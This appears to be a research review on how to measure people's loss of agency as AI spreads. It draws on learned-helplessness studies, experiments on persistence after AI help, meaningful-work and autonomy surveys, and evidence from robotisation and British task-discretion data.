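The revision makes it less likely that easy success with AI would directly cause helplessness, because the passivity it describes begins with something unpleasant and prolonged. But if overcoming difficulty protects people later, those who hand every difficulty to AI may build up less of that protection over time. This is an extrapolation from experiments on rats given electric shocks, and nobody has tested it on people who use AI.

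### Can unearned success make people helpless?

The original theory implied that good outcomes could cause helplessness too, if they came regardless of what the animal did. Maier and Seligman describe an experiment in which pigeons that had received free food were slower to learn to peck a lit key than pigeons that had worked for their food. Critics replied that the birds given free food might instead have learned to stand beside the food hopper. A later experiment changed the design to address part of this objection and again found slower learning after free food.

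Studies of people conflict on whether unearned reward produces helplessness. Benson and Kennelly (1975), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave people insoluble problems and told them they were right whatever they answered, which did not produce helplessness. But Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, reports that other studies of unearned reward had found an effect. Unearned praise is also only a rough model of AI help, because a person who asks a chatbot for an answer knows where it came from and can ask again.

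### Questionnaires for helplessness

A national survey can't expose thousands of people to noise and see who gives up, so it would have to use a questionnaire. The usual one is the Learned Helplessness Scale, a set of 20 statements that Frances Quinless and Margaret Nelson published in 1988. Recent studies of students and AI use 14-statement versions, in which respondents say, for example, how far they agree that studying harder doesn't improve their results. Learned helplessness differs from low self-efficacy, since someone confident in their ability can still believe that nobody will reward their work.

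Measures of attributional style record how people habitually explain events. The Attributional Style Questionnaire (1982) describes 12 imaginary events, six good and six bad. Respondents write down the main cause of each and rate how internal, stable and global it is. The good events may be more useful for studying AI, because someone who starts to credit the software for their successes would rate the causes as less internal. The bad events mainly identify who is vulnerable to helplessness, since a person can have a pessimistic style for decades without losing any influence.

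Both kinds of questionnaire would give a late warning, because helplessness develops after people have repeatedly found that their actions don't matter. Asking people directly how much say they have should detect a loss of say sooner. A later rise in helplessness scores would show that the loss had started to change people's expectations.

### Giving up after AI help

The best evidence on AI and giving up comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. Participants could skip any problem by clicking a button. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision to stop trying.

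In the first experiment, 354 people received 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, while the control group had no AI. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the twelfth problem, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. People with the assistant solved more of the first 12 problems and skipped fewer than the control group. On the final three, they solved 57% on average, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

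Those differences are probably overestimates. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI users could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more people with weak math skills in the AI group.

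The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this with a short test before anyone had AI. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions to that test, and lost it when the AI group lost the assistant. AI users still solved fewer of the final problems, but the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

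The third experiment tested reading comprehension with 201 people. They answered five questions with either GPT-5 or a sidebar of general test-taking tips, then three more without GPT-5. Liu and colleagues counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. AI users did worse on both measures. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers among the 85 AI users, that group's skip rate fell from 0.08 to 0.06. Those two people therefore accounted for a good part of the difference, though the rate was still clearly above the control group's.

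| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate after AI / without AI | Skip rate after AI / without AI | Effect size for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.10, not significant |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.42 |

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly took direct answers had a solve rate of 0.65 and a skip rate of 0.13 on the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications had rates of 0.76 and 0.05, about as good as the control group's 0.77 and 0.07. This suggests that copying answers leads people to solve fewer problems and skip more of them, and that asking for hints does not.

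However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, had a solve rate of 0.89. They had worked alone, like the control group, but did considerably better, so they were probably more able or more motivated. People who took direct answers may have been less able or less motivated. The groups had scored about the same on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

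### Helplessness, or something else?

Liu and colleagues didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, so their experiments don't show whether anyone had come to believe that effort was useless. The AI users were more like the dogs whose panel worked than the paired dogs, because typing a request reliably produced an answer until the experimenters took the AI away. The experiments had no equivalent of the paired dogs, a group that received the same answers at the same moments as the AI users whatever they typed, so they can't separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of having the answers.

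Lost practice explains part of the results. The control group had worked through a dozen fraction problems, while many of the AI users had copied answers. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one, which gave an advantage to people who had worked it out themselves. Liu and colleagues' averages imply that AI users did worse than the control group even on the problems they attempted, which being less willing to try would not explain by itself. In the first experiment, AI users solved about 71% of the problems they didn't skip, against 83% for the control group. In the second, they solved about 79%, against 83%.

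Practice could affect skipping too, since people are more likely to skip a problem they find difficult. But Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that AI use changes how much effort people expect a problem to take. Someone who has just received a dozen answers in seconds may find two minutes of arithmetic unreasonably long. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up too soon. Both of their explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't record how hard or how long the problems seemed. Changed expectations also don't require helplessness, since a person can be sure that effort would succeed and still decide it isn't worthwhile, especially when there is no penalty for skipping.

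Annoyance at losing the AI could still explain some of the difference in persistence in the second experiment. The control group also lost a sidebar, but it held only solutions they had already seen, while the AI users lost a tool that could do the whole task. Only the control group was told to use pen and paper and take their time, and this encouragement may also explain some of their persistence.

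Measuring how far the effect spreads and how long it lasts would help distinguish these explanations. In Hiroto and Seligman's students, helplessness carried over from noise to anagrams, whereas lost practice with fractions shouldn't make people skip reading questions. Annoyance should fade within hours. Liu and colleagues tested people on the same kind of problem immediately after removing the assistant, so their results fit all of these explanations. Their experiments show that about 15 minutes with AI can leave people worse at a task without it. Liu and colleagues call their findings cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis concerns influence over institutions, and connecting the two would take further evidence.

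### What surveys of students can and cannot show

Other researchers have measured helplessness directly, with questionnaires. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* (Cui and Khan, 2026) surveyed 457 students at six Chinese universities that use generative AI in their courses. Scores for dependency on AI and for learned helplessness had a correlation of 0.58, which is high for this kind of research. Students who scored higher on helplessness also tended to report less enjoyment of learning for its own sake, with a correlation of −0.51.

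Cui and Khan propose that students who keep succeeding through AI come to believe that their own thinking has little to do with their results. The Learned Helplessness Scale is poorly suited to measuring this belief. One of its statements, that the student's performance doesn't improve however hard they study, describes failure. A student who gets excellent marks through AI might reject that statement but agree with another, that their efforts have little influence on their success. Adding the answers together would hide this pattern, which Cui and Khan's explanation predicts.

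The two questionnaires also overlap. Six of the 15 statements about AI dependency concern lost autonomy, and one says that other people have told the respondent they can't work or think without AI. Students who feel incapable are likely to agree with both that statement and the ones about helplessness, so part of the correlation may come from asking similar things twice. *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students* (Ayyildiz, 2026) surveyed 650 students in Türkiye about how often they used AI for academic work, but not about dependency. The correlation between frequency of use and helplessness was 0.34. Squaring the correlations shows that helplessness shared about 12% of its variation with AI use in that survey, compared with about 34% with AI dependency in Cui and Khan's. The students and scales also differed, so overlap may not account for the whole gap.

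Neither survey can establish cause and effect. Cui and Khan's model has AI dependency leading to helplessness, while Ayyildiz's has helplessness leading to AI use, partly because helpless students feel alone in their studies and turn to a source of help that won't judge them. Each model fits its own data, since a correlation is the same in both directions, and both papers acknowledge that the order could be different. A third factor, such as a very hard course, could also make students feel helpless and use AI more, even if neither affects the other. Yilmaz (2026), in *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity*, surveyed 1,045 students and treats helplessness as a possible reason for cheating with AI, but notes that direct evidence linking helplessness to AI use is still limited.

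Cui and Khan suggest that universities could use a helplessness test as an early warning that students are about to lose motivation. Their survey measured helplessness and motivation at the same time, so it can't show which changes first. A university would have to test the same students several times, starting before they relied on AI, to see whether helplessness rose before motivation fell. If it also randomly assigned some students to get access to AI later than others, it could test whether AI use caused these changes.

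## How is meaningful work measured, and what does it say about control?

Meaningful-work scales measure whether people find their work worth doing, rather than whether they believe their effort produces results, as learned-helplessness questionnaires do. In surveys that measure both meaning and control, workers with more control tend to find their work more meaningful, but the link is fairly weak. Several large surveys already include questions about meaning, so tracking it would add little expense, but the weak link limits its use as an early warning that people are losing control over their work.

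### Four sets of questions

Psychology's best-established scale of meaningful work is the Work and Meaning Inventory. *Work as Meaning Inventory* (Steger, Dik and Duffy, 2012) presents it as ten statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four concern meaning in general, such as "I have found a meaningful career". Three concern making sense of oneself and the world through work, such as "My work helps me better understand myself". The other three concern the greater good, such as "I know my work makes a positive difference in the world".

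None of the statements covers how much say the respondent has in the work. The greater-good statements come closest, but they are about the effect of the work on others, which can be large even when the worker has very little influence over how the work is done. A radiologist who signs whatever report the software drafts can truthfully say that the work helps patients, even though the reports would be the same if someone else signed them.

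National surveys use shorter sets of questions. The European Working Conditions Survey asks workers how often their job gives them the feeling of work well done and how often they feel they are doing useful work, with answers from "never" to "always". Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, combined the two answers into an index from 0 to 100. The median worker scored about 90, and only about 5% gave negative answers. With so many scores near the top, the index can't distinguish well between contented workers, but it leaves plenty of room for a fall, which is what a warning system needs to detect.

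Britain's Skills and Employment Survey first asked about meaningful work in its 2024 round. It used almost the same two questions and added one about whether the job gives a sense of belonging. *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, by Zhou, Davies and colleagues, reports the answers of 5,465 workers. About 68% had the feeling of a job well done always or most of the time, and three-quarters felt that they were doing useful work as often. About two-thirds felt they belonged. Only 5% rarely or never felt useful. There are no earlier British answers to compare these with, and the series starts after ChatGPT's release.

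Gallup's 2025 Work Purpose Index gives a much gloomier impression. Its three questions cover whether employees believe their work contributes to something important, benefits others and provides daily meaning. FOX 7 Austin reported the result, from an August 2025 survey of 4,475 US workers, under the headline *Fewer than 1 in 5 Americans feel their job has purpose*. But the index sorts people into strong, moderate and low purpose, and the headline appears to count only the first group. The British data would look just as bleak if read as strictly, since only 18% of workers said they always had the feeling of a job well done. American and British workers may feel much the same about their jobs, so anyone comparing surveys has to check which answers each one counted.

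### Multiplying by autonomy

Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, measured control and meaning in the same questionnaire. Employees rate five features of their job from 1 to 7:

- skill variety, or how many different skills the job uses
- task identity, or how far the worker completes a whole piece of work from beginning to end
- task significance, or how much the job affects other people
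- autonomy, or freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it
- feedback, or how clearly the work itself shows whether one is doing it well

Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings into a motivating potential score:

motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose an insurance assessor rates skill variety at 5, task identity at 4 and task significance at 6, which average 5. Autonomy and feedback are also 5, so the job's motivating potential score is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The insurer then brings in software that proposes a settlement for every claim, and the assessor needs a manager's permission to depart from it. If autonomy drops to 2 and nothing else changes, the score drops to 5 × 2 × 5 = 50, a fall of 60%. Adding the five ratings instead would give 25 before the software and 22 after it, a fall of only 12%.

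Multiplying implies that autonomy matters more in jobs that are good in other ways. Each point of autonomy adds 25 points to the assessor's score, but only 4 points in a job that scores 2 on everything else. The evidence doesn't support this. In *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001) confirmed that the five features in Hackman and Oldham's theory are distinct, but they found no evidence for the multiplied score and preferred a simple sum. In a related theory, control protects workers from the strain of a demanding job. *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models* similarly found weak support for multiplying demands by control and some support for adding their effects.

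Another problem with the multiplied score is that its percentage changes depend on how the answers are numbered. A rating scale has no natural zero, so its designers could as easily have numbered the answers 0 to 6. The assessor's score would then fall from 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 4 × 1 × 4 = 16, a loss of 75% instead of 60% for the same answers.

But a simple sum can hide a loss of control. Suppose the insurer's software also grades every decision the assessor makes, which raises the feedback score from 5 to 7. The sum is now 24, only one point lower than before, even though the assessor has lost most of their autonomy. A survey meant to detect disempowerment would therefore have to report autonomy separately, whichever formula it used to score the whole job.

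In Hackman and Oldham's theory, the first three features make work feel meaningful, while autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results. So the assessor's work could stay meaningful after the software arrives. The questionnaire also measures felt responsibility, for instance with an item on whether people think they personally deserve the credit or blame for how their work turns out. That is close to a judgement of agency, and more relevant to the worry about AI than anything in the Work and Meaning Inventory.

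### Three psychological needs and the 60% result

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan connected control to meaning more directly in their self-determination theory. They proposed that people have three basic psychological needs: to feel that they act by their own choice (autonomy), that they can meet challenges (competence), and that they care about others and are cared for (relatedness). They argued that people do work willingly and find it meaningful when it meets these needs, but do it only for the pay, or not at all, when it frustrates them.

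In this theory, a person can have autonomy without having the final say. A pilot who agrees with a safety checklist can follow it exactly and still feel autonomous. So could an employee who trusts an AI system and willingly follows its recommendations, even if the employee no longer influences the outcome.

Nikolova and Cnossen used the theory to explain the answers of 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, from surveys in 2005, 2010 and 2015. Their measure of autonomy is more concrete than the theory's. It covers whether workers can choose the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed, whether they check the quality of their own work, and how often they can take a break when they wish or apply their own ideas. Most of these items concern task discretion. Competence includes skills, learning and solving unforeseen problems, and relatedness includes help from colleagues and managers.

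In Nikolova and Cnossen's model, the three needs explain about 12% of the variation in how meaningful people find their work. The full model, which also includes pay, hours, job security, occupation, industry and country, explains 20.5%. Nikolova and Cnossen divided that 20.5% among the variables by averaging how much each one adds when the variables enter the model in different orders. The three needs accounted for 60% of it, and 0.60 × 20.5% is about 12%. The paper's abstract says the needs explain about 60% of the variation in meaning, which is their share of the variation the model explains.

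That is still far more than income and benefits, which together accounted for less than half a percent of the explained variation in meaning. Relatedness mattered most. Competence had a weaker association with meaning, but answers to its three questions were poorly correlated, and a noisy measure can make a need look less important than it is.

A score 10 points higher on the 100-point autonomy scale went with a score 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on the meaning index. If the same ratio applied to changes over time, a workforce that lost 30 points of autonomy would lose only about 4 points of meaning. Someone monitoring the meaning index could easily overlook a drop that small or attribute it to something else. The loss would be easier to see in answers to the autonomy questions, where the drop would be about seven times as large.

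### Cause, or one person answering twice?

Even this modest association may exaggerate the effect of autonomy, because the same people answered both sets of questions. A cheerful worker may rate everything high, and someone who has just argued with their manager may rate everything low. Such moods would make autonomy and meaning correlate even if neither affected the other.

Nikolova and Cnossen's checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When they compared people who were equally satisfied with their working conditions, which should remove much of the effect of general cheerfulness, the association between autonomy and meaning shrank by less than a fifth. They also grouped workers by age group, sex, education, marital status and country, and analysed the group averages. Individual moods largely cancel out in an average, yet the association was about as strong as before. But averaging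 wouldn't remove a habit that a whole group shares, such as a national custom of answering politely.

Ratings of autonomy also depend on more than mood. Hackman and Oldham had employees and their supervisors rate the same jobs, and the researchers rated each job too after watching it for an hour or two. Across jobs, employees' average ratings of autonomy correlated 0.58 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.76 with the researchers'. So employees were largely describing something that other people could see. The correlations come from a small number of jobs, though, and because they are based on averages, one employee's rating could still be far off.

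Choice of job is harder to rule out. People who care about meaning may look for jobs that offer both meaning and freedom. Meaning could also increase autonomy if people who believe in their work try harder and their employers reward them with more say. Nikolova and Cnossen acknowledge both possibilities and call their results correlational. De Cooman and Stynen (2013) use more causal language, concluding that job resources promote the satisfaction of the three needs and that job demands thwart it. They base this on comparing how well several models fit the data, which is weaker evidence than observing what happens when people's jobs change.

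An employer could avoid having the same person rate both discretion and meaning by asking half of each team about one and half about the other, then comparing the teams. To test whether autonomy affects how meaningful work feels, researchers would need a change in autonomy that workers didn't choose. Industrial robots arrived in some industries before others, which comes close to that, and a firm could get closer by introducing an AI system in randomly chosen offices first.

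### Which tasks AI could take, and which tasks workers would give away

The surveys so far rate whole jobs, but AI usually takes over particular tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 statements about meaning. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate such workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They compared computer-based tasks likely to be exposed to AI with tasks that are not. They called a task exposed if it was in the top quarter of an index that uses patents to estimate what AI could do or greatly speed up.

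Tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's work on a basic layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the task. Ranjit and colleagues describe these as tasks that workers associate with a sense of agency. Less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. These results contradict the common expectation that AI will take over the tedious work and leave people the interesting parts.

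Most of those ratings came from GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, its ratings differed from those of human workers by an average of 1.1 points, which is a lot, though the workers differed from one another by nearly as much. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, including the one for freedom but not the one for creativity. They also counted differences as small as 0.1 points, so the ratings of exposed and unexposed tasks may overlap a great deal.

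Exposure is also only a forecast of what AI could do. Like adoption figures, it doesn't distinguish an art director who chooses among ten AI layouts from one who has to use the layout the tool ranks first.

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used the same workers and tasks to study what people would willingly hand over. It drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them think are pointless. Workers rated each task on five statements, including "The task feels pointless" and "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances". When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, workers' desire for AI to do it completely was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and their rating of how much human involvement it needed was about 0.22 points lower.

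Feelings about tasks varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' information and vital signs less meaningful. A single rating of nursing as a whole would average the two, so it could miss the loss of either task.

Another of Ghia and colleagues' statements is "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". This is nearly a question about actual influence, since people have to imagine acting differently and say what would follow. But they can be wrong. "Process loan applications" was among the tasks that scored high on pointlessness, even though whoever does it can affect who gets a loan. Ghia and colleagues caution that tasks which feel pointless may still serve purposes such as compliance and accountability.

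### Meaning without control, and control without meaning

In the British survey, meaning and control were only loosely related. Zhou and colleagues divided workers into thirds by each feature of their jobs and counted how many in each third always felt they were doing useful work. One of these features, organisational participation, means taking part in wider decisions at work.

| Feature of the job | Always feel useful, lowest third | Always feel useful, highest third | Correlation with meaning index |
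|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial support | 19% | 44% | 0.5 |
| Use of skills | 16% | 42% | 0.4 |
| Organisational participation | 28% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Task discretion | 25% | 44% | 0.3 |
| Pay | 34% | 28% | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.3 means task discretion and meaning share about 9% of their variation. A quarter of the workers with the least discretion always felt useful, while more than half of those with the most discretion did not always feel useful. People in caring and leisure occupations scored highest on meaning, and managers, whose job is to make decisions, scored in the middle.

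Nurses could therefore lose a lot of control without their answers about meaning changing much. Suppose a hospital's software starts to decide which patients a nurse sees first, how long each visit lasts and when to call a doctor. The patients still recover and thank the nurse, who still feels useful. Nikolova and Cnossen observe that teachers and nurses can consider their work meaningful even when they find their duties stressful and unpleasant. A survey about meaning would be least likely to detect a loss of control in such jobs, where a loss of human judgement could do serious harm.

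People can also find their work less meaningful without having lost any influence. Among British workers who thought they might lose their job within a year, 20% always felt useful, compared with 34% of those who felt secure. If frightening news about AI makes people doubt their future, they could rate their work as less meaningful before their employer has introduced any AI. Zhou and colleagues give another example, a developer of deepfake technology for spreading misinformation. The developer may have plenty of skill, autonomy and creativity, but few people would call the work meaningful, because it does harm.

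Questions about meaning can nonetheless detect some losses that questions about discretion would miss. Nikolova and Cnossen describe a 2008 experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec in which people assembled Lego models for pay. The experimenters either acknowledged the finished models or destroyed them. People were willing to do more work, and for less money, when their models were acknowledged. Destroying a model didn't change how much say its builder had over the work, but it left the work with no lasting result. Similarly, if managers ask a chatbot instead of reading an analyst's reports, the analyst still has full control over the reports but no longer affects the managers' decisions.

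Scores for meaningful work are most misleading about control when people give up influence willingly. If loan officers could hand all their applications to AI and spend the day advising customers, many would probably find their work more meaningful, and scores would rise even though the software was now deciding who could borrow.

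## What did earlier automation do to workers' sense of control and meaning?

AI is still new at work, but researchers have surveyed workers through decades of earlier automation in factories and offices. Industrial robots may have slightly reduced European workers' sense of freedom and meaning at work, although the evidence conflicts. British workers have reported a far larger loss of say over their work since 1992. New machines probably explain only part of that loss, and the loss did not predict falls in employment.

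### The factory studies

For *The Man on the Assembly Line* (1952), Charles Walker and Robert Guest interviewed 180 workers at an American car plant. Many were content with their pay but disliked repeating one small task at the conveyor's speed.

Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) concluded that alienation rises as industry moves from craft work to the assembly line and falls again with continuous-process automation. Blauner compared American printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical workers, and divided alienation into powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and estrangement from oneself. Printers still set their own pace and chose their methods. Textile workers, who minded machines, had less freedom, and car workers had the least. In chemical plants, where the product flows continuously through pipes, workers watched gauges, walked about and took responsibility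 for a whole process.

Blauner relied heavily on a 1947 survey and compared different industries at about the same time, instead of following one factory as it automated. The chemical workers may have felt freer because their jobs were secure or their employers prosperous. Ten years after Blauner, Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use new technology to take planning away from workers, in offices as well as factories. Gallie, Felstead and Green (2002) explain in *Changing Patterns of Employee Involvement* that one tradition therefore expected workers' skill and initiative to keep rising, while the other expected them to become ever more subordinate.

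Duncan Gallie's 1978 comparison of British and French oil refineries was evidence against a simple link between technology and alienation. The refineries were highly automated and belonged to the same company, but the French workers resented management's decisions much more than the British did. A machine may limit what workers can decide, but managers still choose how to organise the work around it.

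### Robots in 14 European industries

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) is the most direct attempt to measure what robots do to autonomy and meaning. It uses surveys conducted in 2010, 2015 and 2021, covering about 26,000 workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries. Its meaning index uses the same two questions as Nikolova and Cnossen's earlier study. Its autonomy index covers whether workers can choose or change their methods, their speed and the order of their tasks. Both indexes have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

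Nikolova and colleagues measured robotisation as the increase in industrial robots per 10,000 workers over the four years ending the year before the survey. They had this figure for each worker's industry and country, but did not know whether the worker had ever been near a robot.

Simply comparing industries that bought many robots with those that bought few could mislead. Suppose Spanish car makers face cheap foreign competition and respond by buying robots and supervising their staff more closely. Their workers would report less autonomy just as the robots arrived, even if the robots had no effect on autonomy.

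An instrumental variable can help to separate the two. It is something that changes how many robots an industry buys but affects workers' answers in no other way. Nikolova and colleagues used robot adoption in the same industry in the other countries. If a better welding robot comes onto the market, car makers in France, Germany and Sweden will buy it, whatever is happening to Spanish management. The calculation then has two steps:

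robotisation = a + b × (robotisation of the same industry elsewhere) + controls

autonomy = c + d × (robotisation predicted by the first step) + controls

The second step uses only the part of Spanish robotisation that adoption elsewhere predicts, and leaves out the part that may reflect Spanish circumstances. The estimate of b was 0.68, so adoption elsewhere was a good predictor. The estimate of d was −0.50, about three times as large as the estimate without the instrument.

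On these figures, doubling robotisation lowers meaning by about 0.9% and autonomy by about 1%. A 1% fall in autonomy is half a point on the index, or 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small. Robotisation was also associated with lower competence and relatedness, the other two needs in self-determination theory, but less consistently.

Nikolova and colleagues argue that the effects add up. In 2020, food and drink makers had 74 robots per 10,000 workers, while car makers and other transport manufacturers had 629. Going from 74 to 629 is a 7.5-fold increase, which they multiply by 1%, the loss of autonomy from one doubling, to predict a 7.5% loss. This is probably too high, because their model uses a nearly logarithmic scale, on which each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes only about three doublings, which implies a loss of about 3%.

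### Who lost autonomy

The effect varied widely between workers. Robotisation clearly lowered autonomy among people whose jobs involve repetitive hand or arm movements, with an estimate of −0.85. The estimate for other workers was −0.12, which could be chance. It was −1.30 for people who didn't work with computers and slightly positive for those who did. Dealing with customers or other outsiders seemed to offset a little of the loss.

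Nikolova and colleagues interpret computer use as a sign that the worker controls the technology. That may be right for a technician who programs the robots, but a computer user in a car company may also be an accountant, whose work the robots hardly affect. Workers' sense of meaning fell by about the same amount whether or not they used computers.

Nikolova and colleagues describe a case study of a hospital pharmacy where a new drug-dispensing robot had opposite effects on different workers. Pharmacists had more time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to know where every medicine belonged, now loaded packets where the robot directed them and felt less competent and less autonomous. Technicians gained status because only they had permission to fix the robot, which often broke down. Because the effects differed by job, a survey that reported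 only an average for the pharmacy could have shown no change.

The estimated effect on autonomy was about −0.91 in the 2010 survey and −1.04 in 2015, but only −0.10 in 2021. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that workers may have adapted to robots and learned to benefit from them. However, the 2021 survey took place by telephone during the pandemic, and 54% of its sample had a tertiary education, compared with about 30% in the earlier surveys. A warning system that changed its method like this could miss a real decline.

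### How strong is the evidence that robots were the cause?

The instrument removes the influence of events in one country, but not of events that affect an industry in every country. When Nikolova and colleagues controlled for how easily firms could move an industry's work abroad, the estimates for autonomy and meaning both shrank by about a third. Both remained negative, but the change suggests that some of the apparent effect of robots came from other pressures on the same industries.

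Long-standing differences between industries are harder to rule out. The model adjusts for country, year and occupation, but not for permanent features of each industry. Car assembly gave workers little say long before robots, and car makers buy the most robots in almost every country. The instrument doesn't solve this problem, because both facts are also true of the car industry in other countries. Average autonomy and meaning within each industry also stayed fairly stable from survey to survey, even though the number of robots grew quickly. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that workers in robot-buying industries have less autonomy than it does that their autonomy fell when the robots arrived.

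*Does robotization affect job quality?* (Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer, 2020) compared 80 regions in 12 EU countries to see whether working conditions in industry changed more where robots spread faster between 1995 and 2005. Because the study measured changes over time, a region that had always given its workers little freedom could not affect the result simply by staying the same. It used robot adoption by industry in South Korea as an instrument for adoption in Europe, and found no relevant effect on an index of skills and discretion.

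But that index is a poor measure of control, because decision latitude (choosing the order, speed and methods of one's work and when to take breaks) makes up only a third of it. The other two parts are training and learning, and complex tasks and computer use. If robots lowered decision latitude by 10 points but raised each of the other parts by 5, the index would not change.

The regional averages were also noisy because each covered only about 32 workers (7,764 workers across 80 regions and three survey years). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each average is 1/√32, or about 0.18. An effect as small as the one Nikolova and colleagues report would be very hard to detect.

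The difference in период doesn't seem to explain the conflicting results. Antón and colleagues also looked at 2005 to 2015, which overlaps with the other study's period, and found no effect on any part of job quality. They advise caution about the results for that decade because the financial crisis affected regions very differently and their instrument predicted robot adoption poorly.

Antón and colleagues found that robots made work more intense between 1995 and 2005. One extra robot per thousand workers worsened their work-intensity index by 4 to 5 points out of 100. Part of the index measures tight deadlines and high speed. Another part, which also worsened, measures how much a worker's pace depends on machines, targets, customers, colleagues and bosses. Because the ability to choose one's speed makes up a third of Nikolova and colleagues' autonomy index, the two studies conflict less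 than their main findings suggest. Their results are consistent with a modest loss of control over pace, but neither study establishes that robots caused a large loss of discretion.

### Robots and mental health

Studies suggest that robots can protect workers' physical health while harming their mental health. Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in *Pain or Anxiety?*, found that Chinese manufacturing workers with more exposure to robots had better physical health but more mental stress, particularly if they were older or less educated. Nikolova and colleagues review American research that links robots to fewer workplace injuries, but also to worse mental health and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Another American study found that fewer low-skilled workers reported poor health where robots spread.

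Two studies used the same long-running German household survey, but one found that robots harmed mental health and the other found no effect. In the regions Antón and colleagues studied, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of 9.2 percentage points in the share of workers reporting work-related stress and 3.2 points in the share reporting anxiety.

These outcomes don't clearly indicate lost control, because worry about the future can also cause them. The German study that found harm attributed it to fear of losing one's job, and Norwegian research found that fear of being replaced by machines lowered job satisfaction. By contrast, a study of American and European workers attributed low satisfaction in automatable jobs to monotony and lack of meaning. A survey that asked only about stress would not distinguish present losses of control from expected losses of income.

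### Thirty years of British answers

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey and its predecessors have used the same questions about control since 1992. Workers report how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to, choosing from "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" or "none at all". The task discretion index is the average of their answers to these four questions.

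Between 1992 and 2001, the share answering "a great deal" fell for every question, as Gallie and colleagues showed in their 2002 analysis.

| "A great deal" of influence over | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard they work | 71% | 64% | 51% |
| Which tasks they do | 42% | 33% | 31% |
| How they do them | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Quality standards | 70% | 51% | 52% |

The decline then stopped for about a decade. *Job Control in Britain*, by Inanc, Felstead and colleagues, reports that overall discretion was stable between 2001 and 2012, although after 2006 it rose slightly for women and fell further for men. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports that the share of employees with high discretion then fell again, from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024. Duncan Gallie, writing for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement,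 puts the 1992 figure at 62%.

The definition of high discretion exaggerates this fall. The researchers score each answer from 1 to 4, average the four scores and round the result, and a rounded score of 4 counts as high. Someone who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice averages 3.5, which rounds up to 4. If one of those answers drops one step, the average is 3.25 and the person no longer counts as having high discretion. Small changes in many people's answers can therefore change the headline figure a lot.

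This is largely what happened in the 1990s. The share of British employees with a great deal of influence over how hard they worked fell by 20 percentage points, the share with a fair amount rose by 16, and hardly anyone said they had none. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average for all four questions fell from 2.43 to 2.18, which is a substantial change for a whole workforce.

The decline is too large to be sampling error, since a survey of about 3,000 people has a standard error of about one percentage point. But the response rate dropped from 50% in 2017 to 32% in 2024, so the latest figure may partly reflect who agreed to take part. The second decline had already begun by 2017, so the lower response rate is unlikely to explain all of it.

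### Management, machines and the loss of discretion

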